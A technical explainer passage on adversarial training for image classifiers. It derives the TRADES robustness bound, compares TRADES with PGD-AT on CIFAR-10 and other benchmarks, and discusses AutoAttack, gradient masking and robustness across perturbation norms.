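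For the hinge loss with η = 0.8, the average loss is 1 − 0.6α for scores α between −1 and 1. The best score is 1, with a loss of 0.4. Among scores that aren't positive, the best is 0, with a loss of 1. The gap of 0.6 is also the increase in the probability of a mistake, from 0.2 to 0.8, when the classifier predicts the less likely label.

Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe turned this gap into a general guarantee in 2006. Write R_φ for the average surrogate loss and put a star on the lowest value that any classifier can reach. Then

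$$\psi(R_{\text{nat}} - R_{\text{nat}}^*) \le R_\varphi - R_\varphi^*$$

where ψ is an increasing function that depends on the loss. For the hinge loss, ψ(θ) = θ. A classifier that comes close to the lowest possible surrogate loss therefore also comes close to the lowest possible natural error.

The TRADES bound follows in three steps.

1. Subtract R*_nat from both sides of the decomposition and apply the guarantee. This gives R_rob − R*_nat ≤ ψ⁻¹(R_φ − R*_φ) + R_bdy.
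2. In the boundary error, drop the condition that the classifier is right about the unaltered image. What remains is the probability that the answer changes somewhere in the ball. This can only be larger, because it also counts images near the boundary that the classifier already gets wrong.
3. The answer changes when f(x)f(x′) is negative. Multiplying by a positive number β keeps the sign, and the usual surrogates are at least 1 whenever their argument is zero or negative. So φ(βf(x)f(x′)) is at least 1 for every x′ that changes the answer, and at least 0 otherwise.

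Together these give

$$R_{\text{rob}} - R_{\text{nat}}^* \;\le\; \psi^{-1}(R_\varphi - R_\varphi^*) \;+\; \mathbb{E}\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\varphi\big(\beta f(x)f(x')\big)$$

Zhang and colleagues write 1/λ where this formula has β. To get a training objective, they drop ψ⁻¹ and the starred terms and minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\varphi\big(f(x)y\big) + \max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\varphi\big(\beta f(x)f(x')\big)\Big]$$

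They rely on β to make up, roughly, for the missing ψ⁻¹.

### How tight is the bound?

PGD-AT's objective is also an upper bound on the robust error. Zhang and colleagues argue that this bound may be loose, but whether it is looser than the TRADES bound depends on the classifier. This example uses the hinge loss with β = 1 and assumes that some classifier can reach zero surrogate loss. If an image has f(x)y = 2 and the lowest value within its ball is 0.5, it adds 0.5 to PGD-AT's bound and nothing to the TRADES bound. If those values are 0.5 and 0.25, the image adds 0.75 to PGD-AT's bound and 1.375 to the TRADES bound. Neither image adds to the robust error, because no attack within the ball succeeds on either.

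A second theorem gives a matching lower bound. For any excess robust error θ between 0 and 1, there are a data distribution, a classifier and a value of β for which the upper bound is arbitrarily close to exact. So no smaller bound of the same form holds for all distributions and classifiers.

But the theorem does not show that the bound is tight for a trained network on real images. Its proof constructs a distribution on two points and a classifier whose score is negative everywhere. That classifier has no decision boundary, so its boundary error is zero and all its error is natural error. A large enough β then makes the penalty arbitrarily small. The proof does not establish how well the penalty, which is the term TRADES adds, tracks the boundary error when that error is not zero.

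Zhang and colleagues also checked the bound on real data, using a network that distinguishes the digits 1 and 3 at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. For four values of β, the two sides of the bound differed by 0.0059 to 0.0068. These gaps are small in absolute terms but about as large as the excess robust error, which was 0.0057 to 0.0066, so the bound was about twice the quantity it bounds. The problem is also too easy for the results to be a good guide to CIFAR-10.

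### From two classes to many

With ten classes there is no single score whose sign gives the answer, so f(x)f(x′) has no direct equivalent. Zhang and colleagues replace φ with a loss ℒ suited to many classes:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(f(x),y\big) + \beta\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(f(x),f(x')\big)\Big]$$

In practice, the loss on the unaltered image is cross-entropy, and the penalty is the KL divergence between the class probabilities at x and at x′. Zhang and colleagues call this multi-class extension a heuristic and prove no bound for it. Here β multiplies the whole penalty, whereas in the two-class bound it multiplies the product inside φ.

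TRADES requires the penalty to use a classification-calibrated loss. Adversarial logit pairing, an earlier method, used the Euclidean distance between the model's outputs on the clean and adversarial inputs, which is not guaranteed to be calibrated. It also chose adversarial examples to maximize the loss against the true label, as PGD-AT does, instead of the penalty.

*THAT* (2021) raises the problem that, when there are many classes, those with almost no probability can contribute most of the KL divergence. Suppose the natural prediction gives 0.5 to the correct class and 0.0005 to each of 1,000 others. At x′ the correct class still has 0.5, but 500 of the others have risen to 0.0009 and the other 500 have fallen to 0.0001. The predicted class and its probability are unchanged, yet the KL divergence is 0.26.

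### One training step

For each batch, TRADES does the following.

1. Compute the class probabilities for each unaltered image x.
2. Copy the image and add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to every pixel value.
3. Run PGD on the copy, with the KL divergence from the natural prediction as the quantity to increase.
4. Take one gradient step on θ to reduce the natural loss plus β times the KL divergence at the final point x′.

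For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues used 10 steps of size 0.007 at radius 0.031. Teymourian and colleagues still used 10 steps in 2026, with β = 6.

The noise is necessary because the search can't start from the image itself. At x′ = x the two predictions are identical, so the KL divergence is at its minimum of zero. Its gradient is therefore also zero, and PGD would never move. With respect to the class scores at x′, this gradient is q − p, where p is the natural prediction and q is the prediction at x′. PGD-AT can start from the image itself because it uses the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient is q minus a vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. For example, if the natural prediction is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and class 1 is correct, the cross-entropy gradient at the image is (−0.4, 0.3, 0.1).

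The noise can be tiny, about a quarter of one level on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, because PGD uses only the gradient's sign. The first step moves the pixel values by the full 0.007 however small the gradient is. PGD-AT instead starts from a random point anywhere in the ball.

The update in step 4 changes the predictions at both x and x′, so it can reduce the penalty by moving the prediction at x′ closer to the one at x or by making the prediction at x less confident. A network that gave the same prediction for every input would have zero penalty, and only the natural loss keeps training from producing such a network.

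### Different searches choose different points

PGD-AT looks for the point where the classifier does worst on the true label, and TRADES for the point where the prediction changes most. *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training* (2021) describes the difference in much the same way. The two can disagree. Suppose there are three classes, class 1 is correct, and the search has two points to choose from:

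| Point | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Cross-entropy | KL divergence from natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered image | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0 |
| A | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 1.05 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.41 |

Both points fool the classifier. Cross-entropy depends only on the correct class, whose probability is lower at A, so PGD-AT trains on A. The KL divergence depends on all three classes. For B it is

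$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} + 0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.1} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.24 + 0.33 - 0.16 = 0.41$$

TRADES therefore trains on B. With β = 6, the image's total loss is 0.51 + 6 × 0.41, or about 2.98.

The largest term in that sum comes from class 2, a wrong class that became less likely. The KL divergence counts any change in the prediction, including one that helps. At another point C, the prediction might be (0.95, 0.04, 0.01), which is right and far more confident than before. Its cross-entropy is 0.05, but its KL divergence is 0.56, so TRADES would choose C over B and then train the network to be less confident there.

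The order of the two predictions in the penalty affects the result here, and Zhang and colleagues note that one may swap them. With the prediction at x′ first, B scores 0.53 and C scores 0.33, so the search would return B.

### The original results

Zhang and colleagues trained a wide residual network, 34 layers deep and 10 times the standard width, on CIFAR-10. They attacked it with 20-step PGD at radius 0.031 and compared it with the network that Mądry and colleagues had released:

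| Training | Natural accuracy | PGD, 20 steps, 0.031 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT (2017) | 87.30% | 47.04% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 88.64% | 49.14% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.92% | 56.61% |

With β = 1, TRADES had higher natural and robust accuracy than PGD-AT. With β = 6, its natural accuracy was 2.4 points lower than PGD-AT's, but its robust accuracy was 9.6 points higher. Running the PGD attack for 1,000 steps instead of 20 lowered robust accuracy at β = 6 only to 56.43%.

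Other attacks lowered accuracy further. Zhang, Yu and colleagues released the β = 6 TRADES network for anyone to attack, and the best entry on their list, from December 2020, reduced its accuracy to 52.92%, just below the 53.08% under AutoAttack. TRADES is still nine points ahead of the 2017 PGD-AT network under AutoAttack, so it keeps most of its lead. On MNIST at radius 0.3, the two methods were almost level under 40-step PGD, with 96.07% accuracy for TRADES and 96.01% for PGD-AT.

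A consistency penalty evidently adds very little robustness without the worst-case search. An older method also penalised differences between predictions, but it compared each image with a copy that had random Gaussian noise added. When Zhang and colleagues implemented it on CIFAR-10, its natural accuracy was 94.64% and its accuracy under 20-step PGD was 0.15%.

The TRADES paper also reports tests against attackers without access to the network. On PGD examples made on an ordinarily trained network, TRADES with β = 1 scored 87.60% and the paper's own PGD-AT network scored 84.39%. The 3.2-point lead is almost exactly the difference in natural accuracy, so it is not evidence of greater robustness. When each robust network was tested on examples made on the other, TRADES led by 4.1 points, about one point more than the difference in natural accuracy.

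TRADES also won the robust model track of the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, out of 1,995 submissions. The contest used Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The models returned only a label, so attackers had no gradients or probabilities. The organisers attacked each model with the five best entries from the contest's untargeted attack track and measured the smallest ℓ2 change that made it fail. The average for TRADES was 11.41% larger than the runner-up's. This was a hard test because other people had designed the attacks, but the entries differed in much more than their loss functions, so we can't tell from the result how much the TRADES loss contributed.

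### Wrong predictions and unlabelled images

The penalty contains no label because step 2 of the bound drops the condition that the classifier is right. It encourages the prediction to stay the same throughout the ball as on the natural input, even when that prediction is wrong.

Suppose class 1 is correct, but the classifier wrongly predicts (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) on the natural image. At another point in the ball, it predicts (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), which is right. The KL divergence between these predictions is 0.21, so with β = 6 the penalty is 1.25, slightly more than the natural loss of 1.20. Training can lower the penalty by making the classifier wrong at the second point as well. PGD-AT does not reward this, because it always trains towards the true label.

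The natural loss counteracts this by pushing the prediction for the unaltered image toward the correct label. Once that prediction is correct, the penalty pushes predictions in the rest of the ball to match it. The harm should therefore be greatest early in training and for images that the network never learns. MART, a later variant, treats misclassified images differently.

The TRADES penalty needs no labels, so it can use unlabelled images, an advantage that Zhang and colleagues point out. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) added 500,000 images from a large web collection to CIFAR-10. With TRADES, robust accuracy at radius 8/255 rose from 51.91% to 59.45%.

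However, PGD-AT gained just as much, going from 50.80% to 58.41%. It needs labels, but an ordinary classifier trained on CIFAR-10 had predicted them for the extra images. Those predicted labels were good enough that not needing labels gave TRADES no visible advantage in that experiment.

*Robust self-training* combines the two ideas. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes a version for TRADES in which the penalty on an unlabelled image compares the network's prediction at x′ with the prediction of a separate, ordinarily trained network. This target stays fixed during training, so the network cannot lower the penalty by weakening its own prediction on the natural image. The target can still be wrong, but an ordinary network makes fewer errors on natural images than a robust one.

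### PGD-AT and TRADES under equal settings

The original comparison was between a 2019 training recipe and a 2017 one. Pang and colleagues found several differences between the TRADES code and a strong later version of PGD-AT. TRADES used a weight decay of 0.0002, while the PGD-AT code used 0.0005. For batch normalisation during the search, TRADES used stored averages and the PGD-AT code used statistics from the current batch.

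Weight decay turned out to matter more than the choice of method. For the 34-layer network of width 10, with batch statistics in the search, AutoAttack at radius 8/255 gave these results:

| Weight decay | PGD-AT | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 48.72% | 50.94% |
| 0.0005 | 52.19% | 53.83% |

TRADES leads in both rows, by 2.2 and 1.6 points. But PGD-AT with the higher weight decay beats TRADES with the lower one, so a comparison with unmatched weight decay could have favoured either method. With a network twice as wide, the change in weight decay alone raised TRADES from 50.59% to 54.39%, which put it back at the top of the AutoAttack leaderboard among methods without extra data.

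Gowal and colleagues trained models with both methods in a single code base. Wang and Liu (2025) did the same in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, averaging three runs of each method. The table below shows the CIFAR-10 results at radius 8/255. Pang and colleagues' figures are for a weight decay of 0.0005 and stored averages. "WRN-34-10" is a wide residual network with 34 layers and 10 times the standard width. Robust accuracy is measured with AutoAttack, except in Gowal and colleagues' results, which use a similar mixture of strong attacks.

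| Comparison | PGD-AT natural | PGD-AT robust | TRADES natural | TRADES robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues, ResNet-18 | 83.48% | 48.75% | 81.45% | 49.06% |
| Pang and colleagues, WRN-34-10 | 87.38% | 51.93% | 85.48% | 53.80% |
| Pang and colleagues, WRN-34-20 | 87.62% | 53.14% | 86.43% | 54.39% |
| Gowal and colleagues, WRN-28-10 | 84.85% | 50.80% | 82.74% | 51.91% |
| Gowal and colleagues, WRN-28-10, extra images | 90.93% | 58.41% | 88.36% | 59.45% |
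| Wang and Liu, ResNet-18 | 82.92% | 46.74% | 79.67% | 47.62% |

TRADES has higher robust accuracy and lower natural accuracy than PGD-AT in every row. Its boundary error is 2.3 to 4.1 points lower, but its natural error is 1.2 to 3.3 points higher, which offsets much of the gain and leaves robust accuracy 0.3 to 1.9 points higher. This improvement is probably real, at least for the larger networks. Gowal and colleagues trained ten PGD-AT networks on CIFAR-10 alone, and the networks' robust accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.23 points, compared with a TRADES lead of 1.1. Still, most of the original nine-point lead must have come from the training recipe. That recipe included early stopping, and Rice and colleagues reported in 2020 that PGD-AT with early stopping could match TRADES. Gowal and colleagues stopped both methods early and still found TRADES slightly ahead.

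The advantage doesn't carry over reliably to other data sets. Wang and Liu also tested CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and Tiny ImageNet, with 200. These are their results under AutoAttack:

| Data set | PGD-AT, ℓ∞ | TRADES, ℓ∞ | PGD-AT, ℓ2 | TRADES, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.74% | 47.62% | 66.36% | 65.93% |
| CIFAR-100 | 25.02% | 24.51% | 39.27% | 40.15% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 17.07% | 16.60% | 40.90% | 42.33% |

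Under ℓ∞ perturbations, TRADES falls behind PGD-AT once there are 100 classes or more, as one would expect if low-probability classes dominate the KL divergence. The pattern reverses under ℓ2 perturbations, with TRADES behind on CIFAR-10 and furthest ahead on Tiny ImageNet, so the number of classes alone can't explain both results.

Which method scores higher can also depend on the attack. Under 20-step PGD, TRADES led on CIFAR-100 with ℓ∞ perturbations (29.36% against 28.80%) and on CIFAR-10 with ℓ2 perturbations (68.60% against 67.92%). AutoAttack reversed both results, so PGD alone is not enough to rank methods this close.

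Networks trained with PGD-AT and TRADES differ internally. In *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that late in PGD-AT training, the values in the last layer before the class scores cluster tightly around one point per class, with the points spread out at equal angles. Original and adversarial images have the same arrangement. The effect was much weaker with TRADES, although the network fitted the training data equally well. Since both kinds of network are robust, this clustering doesn't seem to be necessary for robustness.

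The two methods nevertheless tend to fail on the same images. In *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained CIFAR-10 networks with PGD-AT, TRADES, MART and one other method, and attacked each with 10-step PGD. For more than 80% of the test images, either all four networks withstood the attack or all four failed.

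## What can a gradient search around one image fail to find?

A gradient search around one image can miss adversarial examples inside the ball, which makes the network look more robust than it is. It also can't find examples outside the ball, because both training and testing are confined to it. Missed examples inside the ball inflated the robust accuracy first reported for the best-known PGD-AT and TRADES networks on CIFAR-10 by about three percentage points, and that of other defences by up to 64. Examples outside the ball can eliminate most of a network's accuracy. One MNIST network kept 91% accuracy under the ℓ∞ attacks it had trained on but only 11% under ℓ2 attacks.

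### Attacks and certificates

Accuracy measured under attack is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because a failed attack doesn't rule out a point elsewhere in the ball that fools the model. Even the 100,000 restarts that Mądry and colleagues ran on five images couldn't rule out such a point.

A lower bound needs a certificate, which is a proof that no allowed change alters the answer. This proof is easy for the linear ship-or-truck classifier, because no ℓ∞ change of 8/255 moves its score by more than 0.96. Any truck with a score below −0.96 is therefore safe. For a deep network, one can bound the values each unit can take as the pixels vary, working layer by layer. These bounds usually get looser with each layer, so the method may fail to certify an image that is safe.

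Together, the two bounds can confine robust accuracy to a narrow range. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) tested an MNIST network trained for certification. Its certified accuracy at radius 0.3 is 93.32%, and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, so no later attack at that radius can lower the measured accuracy by more than 0.64 points. The network also had the highest accuracy under attack of the nine MNIST networks they tested.

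CIFAR-10 is much harder to certify. Zhang and colleagues' TRADES comparison included a 2018 network trained for provable robustness, which had an accuracy of only 27.07% on natural images and 23.54% under PGD at radius 0.031. Croce and Hein judged in 2020 that certified defences could not yet compete with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at large radii. So most of the evidence about the robustness of PGD-AT and TRADES networks comes from attacks, and it depends on the quality of those attacks.

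### What AutoAttack adds to PGD

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to need no tuning, because a badly tuned attack flatters the defence. Its four parts fail in different circumstances:

- **APGD on the cross-entropy loss.** This is PGD with an automatic step size. The first steps are twice the radius, to explore the ball. At set checkpoints the attack halves the step if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the search has stalled, and it resumes from the best point so far.
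- **Targeted APGD.** This runs the same search nine times, each time trying to push the score of one particular wrong class above that of the correct class.
- **FAB.** This looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and succeeds if that change fits inside the ball.
- **Square Attack.** This makes random changes and keeps those that help. It uses up to 5,000 queries and no gradients.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255 for PGD-AT and 0.031 for the other rows. The last two rows show defences by Atzmon and colleagues (2019) and Xiao and colleagues (2020).

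| Network | APGD | Targeted APGD | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES (2019) | 55.28% | 53.10% | 53.45% | 59.43% | 53.08% |
| PGD-AT (2017) | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

The TRADES network had scored 56.61% under 20-step PGD, so that test overstated its robustness by at least 3.5 points. Increasing the number of steps to 1,000 exposed almost none of that gap. Setting the step size automatically lowered the score by about another point, and targeting each wrong class in turn lowered it by two more. The other three attacks combined then fooled the network on only two more of the 10,000 images. PGD-AT also lost about three points.

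Aiming a search at a specific wrong class can find errors that maximising the loss misses. Suppose one point in the ball has class probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, and another has 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05, where class 1 is correct. The cross-entropy loss is higher at the first point (0.92 against 0.80), but the classifier still labels that point correctly. A search for the highest loss picks the first point and misses the error at the second, while a search aimed at class 2 finds it. Robey and colleagues pointed out this mismatch between the loss and the attacker's goal. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes BETA, an attack built on the same idea, which matched AutoAttack's estimates using a standard optimiser and no restarts.

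Other defences did far worse than these two. Croce and Hein tested 49 networks without random components, and for all but one, AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported. Accuracy dropped by more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and by more than 30 for eight. The largest drop was on MNIST, where one network's accuracy fell from 64.25% to 0%.

### Gradient masking

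Drops of that size usually indicate gradient masking, where adversarial examples exist but the network's gradients don't lead an attacker to them. Athalye and colleagues broke defences that spoiled gradients by design, but training can also produce gradient masking unintentionally.

A gradient search can miss adversarial examples when the classifier is extremely confident. If a classifier gives scores of 2, 1 and 0, multiplying every score by 1,000 leaves its predictions unchanged, but the probability of the second class becomes about e^(−1000), which a computer rounds to zero. The cross-entropy gradient is then exactly zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein found that nearly every entry of the gradient was zero in the network by Atzmon and colleagues, and that dividing the scores by a constant made PGD far more effective.

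Targeted APGD avoids vanishing gradients by using a different loss. The untargeted version of that loss is the negative of the gap between the correct class's score and the highest wrong one, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. It equals −0.5 when the correct class scores 2 and the others score 1 and 0, and also when those scores are 2,000, 1,000 and 0. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports the same vanishing gradients in two-class networks that read voting ballots. The loss needs at least three classes, so the paper uses a modified version to attack them.

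Several signs can reveal gradient masking. A larger ball contains every smaller one, so accuracy under a good attack can't rise with the radius, yet for one of the ballot networks the results under APGD went both up and down as the radius grew. An attack without gradients should also do worse than one with them, as Square Attack does on the TRADES and PGD-AT networks in the table, but on the other two networks it beats APGD by 20 to 32 points. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) describes another sign. In an undefended network the loss climbs quickly along the gradient and stays high, so a gradient that doesn't point towards higher loss may be a sign of masking. The paper identified Adversarial Interpolation as one of the methods that mask gradients. AutoAttack cut that method's reported accuracy from 68.7% to 36.45%.

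### TRADES runs that only look robust

The released TRADES network shows no such traces, and *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) concluded that standard PGD-AT and TRADES models do not suffer from masking. But this is not true of every network trained with TRADES. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li and colleagues (2024) found that some training runs produce a network whose PGD accuracy on validation images is far above its AutoAttack accuracy on test images. They call the effect probabilistic. It was more likely with a low β, small batches, a high learning rate or many classes, so it was more common on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10.

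The TRADES penalty depends on the point that PGD returns. A network can reduce it by keeping its predictions stable throughout the ball, or by making PGD end at a point where the prediction barely changes, even if it changes more elsewhere in the ball. A low training loss doesn't show which has happened.

A quick check is to run Square Attack beside PGD and compare. Li and colleagues also used the first-order stationary condition (FOSC), which measures how much the search still had to gain when it stopped. If g is the gradient at the final point x′, then for an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around x,

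$$\mathrm{FOSC}(x') = \varepsilon\|g\|_1 - (x'-x)\cdot g$$

The first term is the largest increase that a linear function with gradient g could have from the centre of the ball, and the second is the part of that increase the search has already achieved. In the two-pixel example of PGD, the search stopped after seven steps at (8, 3), where the gradient is (13, 3). The FOSC there is 8 × 16 − 113 = 15, which equals the difference between the loss of 89 and the true maximum of 104. At the corner (8, 8) it is zero. A high value means that the search has not converged, as expected on a jagged loss surface. However, FOSC is also zero when the gradient vanishes, so it would miss masking caused by extreme confidence, and one still needs an attack that doesn't use gradients.

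Some of the affected runs recovered on their own later in training. This led Li and colleagues to propose adding Gaussian noise to the inputs as a remedy whenever the FOSC passes a threshold. They also recommend safer settings, or retraining if a network is affected.

*Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, accepts the diagnosis but lists gradient masking as "still evolving", because no single procedure covers all the kinds of system that people now test. The risky settings also remain in use. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), a large benchmark, fixed β at 1 on the grounds that tuning it would give TRADES an unfair advantage over PGD-AT, which has no such parameter. That is fair for a comparison, but it makes false robustness more likely in TRADES, so PGD results alone would not be enough to show that those models are robust.

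### How much AutoAttack still misses

AutoAttack also gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) notes that RobustBench lists a best known accuracy beside each AutoAttack result. The two can differ. For example, the accuracy of the network by Xiao and colleagues fell from 18.50% to 7.40% in a longer run.

For most networks, the remaining gap seems small. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) tested 30 robust networks with a large pool of attacks that search for the smallest successful change to each image. They plotted accuracy against radius and measured how much each attack reduced the area under the curve, as a share of the whole pool's reduction. Under ℓ∞ changes, AutoAttack reached 98.3% to 99.9% of the pool's result. Under ℓ1 and ℓ2 it was usually close, but dropped below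 94% on its worst networks. The pool's result is only the best that known attacks achieve, so this comparison would not reveal a weakness they all share.

The same curves give a reason to test at more than one radius. Under ℓ2 changes, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved at least five places in the ranking as the radius varied. Under ℓ∞, Scionis and colleagues found that only one pair of networks swapped places beyond the standard radius, so RobustBench's main ranking is less fragile than one might infer from the ℓ2 result.

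### Beyond the training radius

PGD-AT trains a network for one radius. Mądry and colleagues found that their networks did as well or better at smaller radii, as expected, but that accuracy on MNIST dropped sharply soon after the radius passed 0.3. This happens because the thresholds in the network's first layer stop working once an attacker is allowed to push a black pixel past them.

Training at a larger radius did not help. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-Based Adversarial Examples*, repeated the MNIST training at radii from 0.1 to 1.0, with these results:

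| Training and test radius | Natural accuracy | PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.38% | 95.53% |
| 0.2 | 99.00% | 92.65% |
| 0.3 | 98.16% | 91.14% |
| 0.4 | 11.35% | 11.35% |

Exactly 11.35% of the MNIST test images are ones, so the last network had evidently learned to predict "one" for every image. Failure is unavoidable above a perturbation limit of 0.5, where any image can be turned into a uniform grey square. At 0.4, however, a black pixel can rise only to 0.4 and a white pixel can fall only to 0.6, so most of the digit is still recoverable in principle. The collapse at 0.4 therefore looks more like a failure of training than a limit of the task.

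### Other norms

An attacker can leave the ℓ∞ ball by changing only a few pixels by a large amount. An ℓ2 change of length 2 can turn four MNIST pixels from black to white. The ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values, measures such sparse changes even more directly, and a limit of 10 allows ten such flips.

Early results also made PGD-AT look good here. Mądry and colleagues reported that their MNIST network, trained only on ℓ∞ changes, kept quite good accuracy under PGD even at an ℓ2 radius of 4.5. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) attributed this to the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.3 extending to an ℓ2 length of 8.4. But the ball extends that far only at its corners, where every pixel has changed by 0.3, and it contains no change that flips even one pixel between black and white.

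Stronger attacks overturned the result. Sharma and Chen made adversarial examples on three ordinary networks, favouring small ℓ1 changes, and tested them on the robust network without using its gradients. The examples fooled it 94.5% of the time, with perturbations that had an average ℓ2 length of 4.19. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018) reduced the PGD-AT network's accuracy to 67.3% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.5.

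Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, traced the false result to the same threshold in the first layer. A black pixel has no effect on the network until its value passes about 0.3, so its gradient is zero below that point. An ℓ∞ attack can't pass the threshold anyway, so the zero gradient doesn't weaken it. An ℓ2 attack could pass it, but PGD fails to find the change because it has no gradient to follow. The ℓ2 test was therefore badly wrong, although the ℓ∞ test of the same network was roughly right.

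### When one kind of robustness costs another

Tramèr and Boneh used a simple artificial task to prove that training on several norms cannot always make a model robust to all of them. The label y is +1 or −1. One strong feature x₀ equals y with probability p₀. The other d features are weak, and each is drawn from a normal distribution with mean yη and variance 1, where η shrinks as 1/√d.

With d = 10,000 and η = 0.02, the sum of the weak features has a mean of ±200 and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the right label about 98% of the time. An ℓ∞ attacker with radius 0.04 can shift every weak feature from its +1 distribution to its −1 distribution. This moves the sum by 400, but the attacker can change x₀ by only 0.04. An ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 2 can flip x₀ from +1 to −1 but move the sum by only 2.

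No classifier can resist both attackers. Suppose the ℓ∞ attacker shifts the weak features of a +1 example, and the ℓ1 attacker flips the strong feature, x₀, of a −1 example. The results have the same distribution, with x₀ pointing to +1 and the weak features to −1, but their correct labels are opposite, so any prediction is wrong for one of them. The classifier's error averaged over the two attacks is therefore at least 50%, no better than always predicting the same class. Tramèr and Boneh proved a nearly identical result for ℓ∞ changes combined with small rotations and shifts of the image.

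Real images may not behave like this task, and the conflict they measured on real images was milder. The table shows their MNIST results, with radii of 0.3 for ℓ∞, 10 for ℓ1 and 2 for ℓ2. The last column counts an image only if the network withstands all three types of attack on it.

| Trained on | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 6.8% |
| ℓ1 only | 0.0% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 0.0% |
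| ℓ2 only | 0.4% | 68.0% | 71.8% | 0.4% |
| Worst of the three for each image | 71.7% | 62.6% | 56.0% | 52.4% |

Without any conflict, one network could reach 71.8% in the last column, the lowest of the three single-attack results. Part of the 19-point shortfall comes from masking. The network trained on all three attacks also learned the threshold trick, which gave it real protection against ℓ∞ changes but hid its weakness to the other two. PGD training in general carries this risk, since the network learned to make the gradient search fail even though it was trained on a strong attack.

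The shortfall was smaller on CIFAR-10. A network trained on both ℓ∞ changes of 4/255 and ℓ1 changes of 2000/255 reached 61.1% accuracy against the worse of the two, where the best possible accuracy was 66.2%. A network trained only on ℓ∞ changes reached 16.4%. Attackers can also combine types of change. The network trained on ℓ∞ changes and rotations withstood both, applied separately, on 65.7% of images, but on only 56.0% when Tramèr and Boneh combined a weaker version of each.

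The problem persists in recent work. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) started from an ℓ∞-robust CIFAR-10 network and measured how training against each of 21 attacks affected robustness to the others. The gains and losses summed to slightly less than zero. *S2O* (2026) shows progress on a fixed list of norms, with the best results so far for one training framework's combined test against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. But *Auto-ART* cites a broader benchmark of 16 models under nine attack types at 20 strengths, where worst-case accuracy was below random guessing.

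### A separate limitation

Every failure so far could occur in a data set of one image. Even with each image attacked separately, a better search would fix the failures inside the ball, and a better choice of allowed changes would at least expose those outside it. Using the same radius for every image is a separate limitation. The certificate for the MNIST network almost rules out undiscovered attacks at radius 0.3, but it does not cover an attacker who perturbs one image by 0.2 and another by 0.4.

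## What changes when the attacker may share one budget across all images?

An attacker with a shared budget can move some images further than ε by moving others less. In a worked example with four images, this lowers accuracy from 50% to 10.25%, or to 0% under a looser form of the limit. The extra drop comes entirely from limiting the average change across images instead of the change to each image.

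### Separate searches are enough at a fixed radius

Perturbing each image independently is harmless at a fixed radius, because the joint search then splits into a separate search for each image. Bui and colleagues, however, criticise PGD-AT and TRADES for "independently perturbing each data sample", and expect an adversary that moves the whole distribution to be more useful for training.

The same is true of an attacker who moves a whole distribution, as long as no part of it moves further than ε. Making this precise requires a distance between distributions. A transport plan (or coupling) from a distribution P to a distribution Q specifies how much probability mass to move from each point of P to each point of Q. The distance W∞(P, Q) is the smallest r for which some plan moves no mass further than r. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024)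 gives an informal description, in which Q is within ε of P if perturbing each point of P by at most ε can produce Q. The attacker may change pixels but not the true label, so any move between labels counts as infinitely long.

The pointwise worst case equals the worst case over this W∞ ball:

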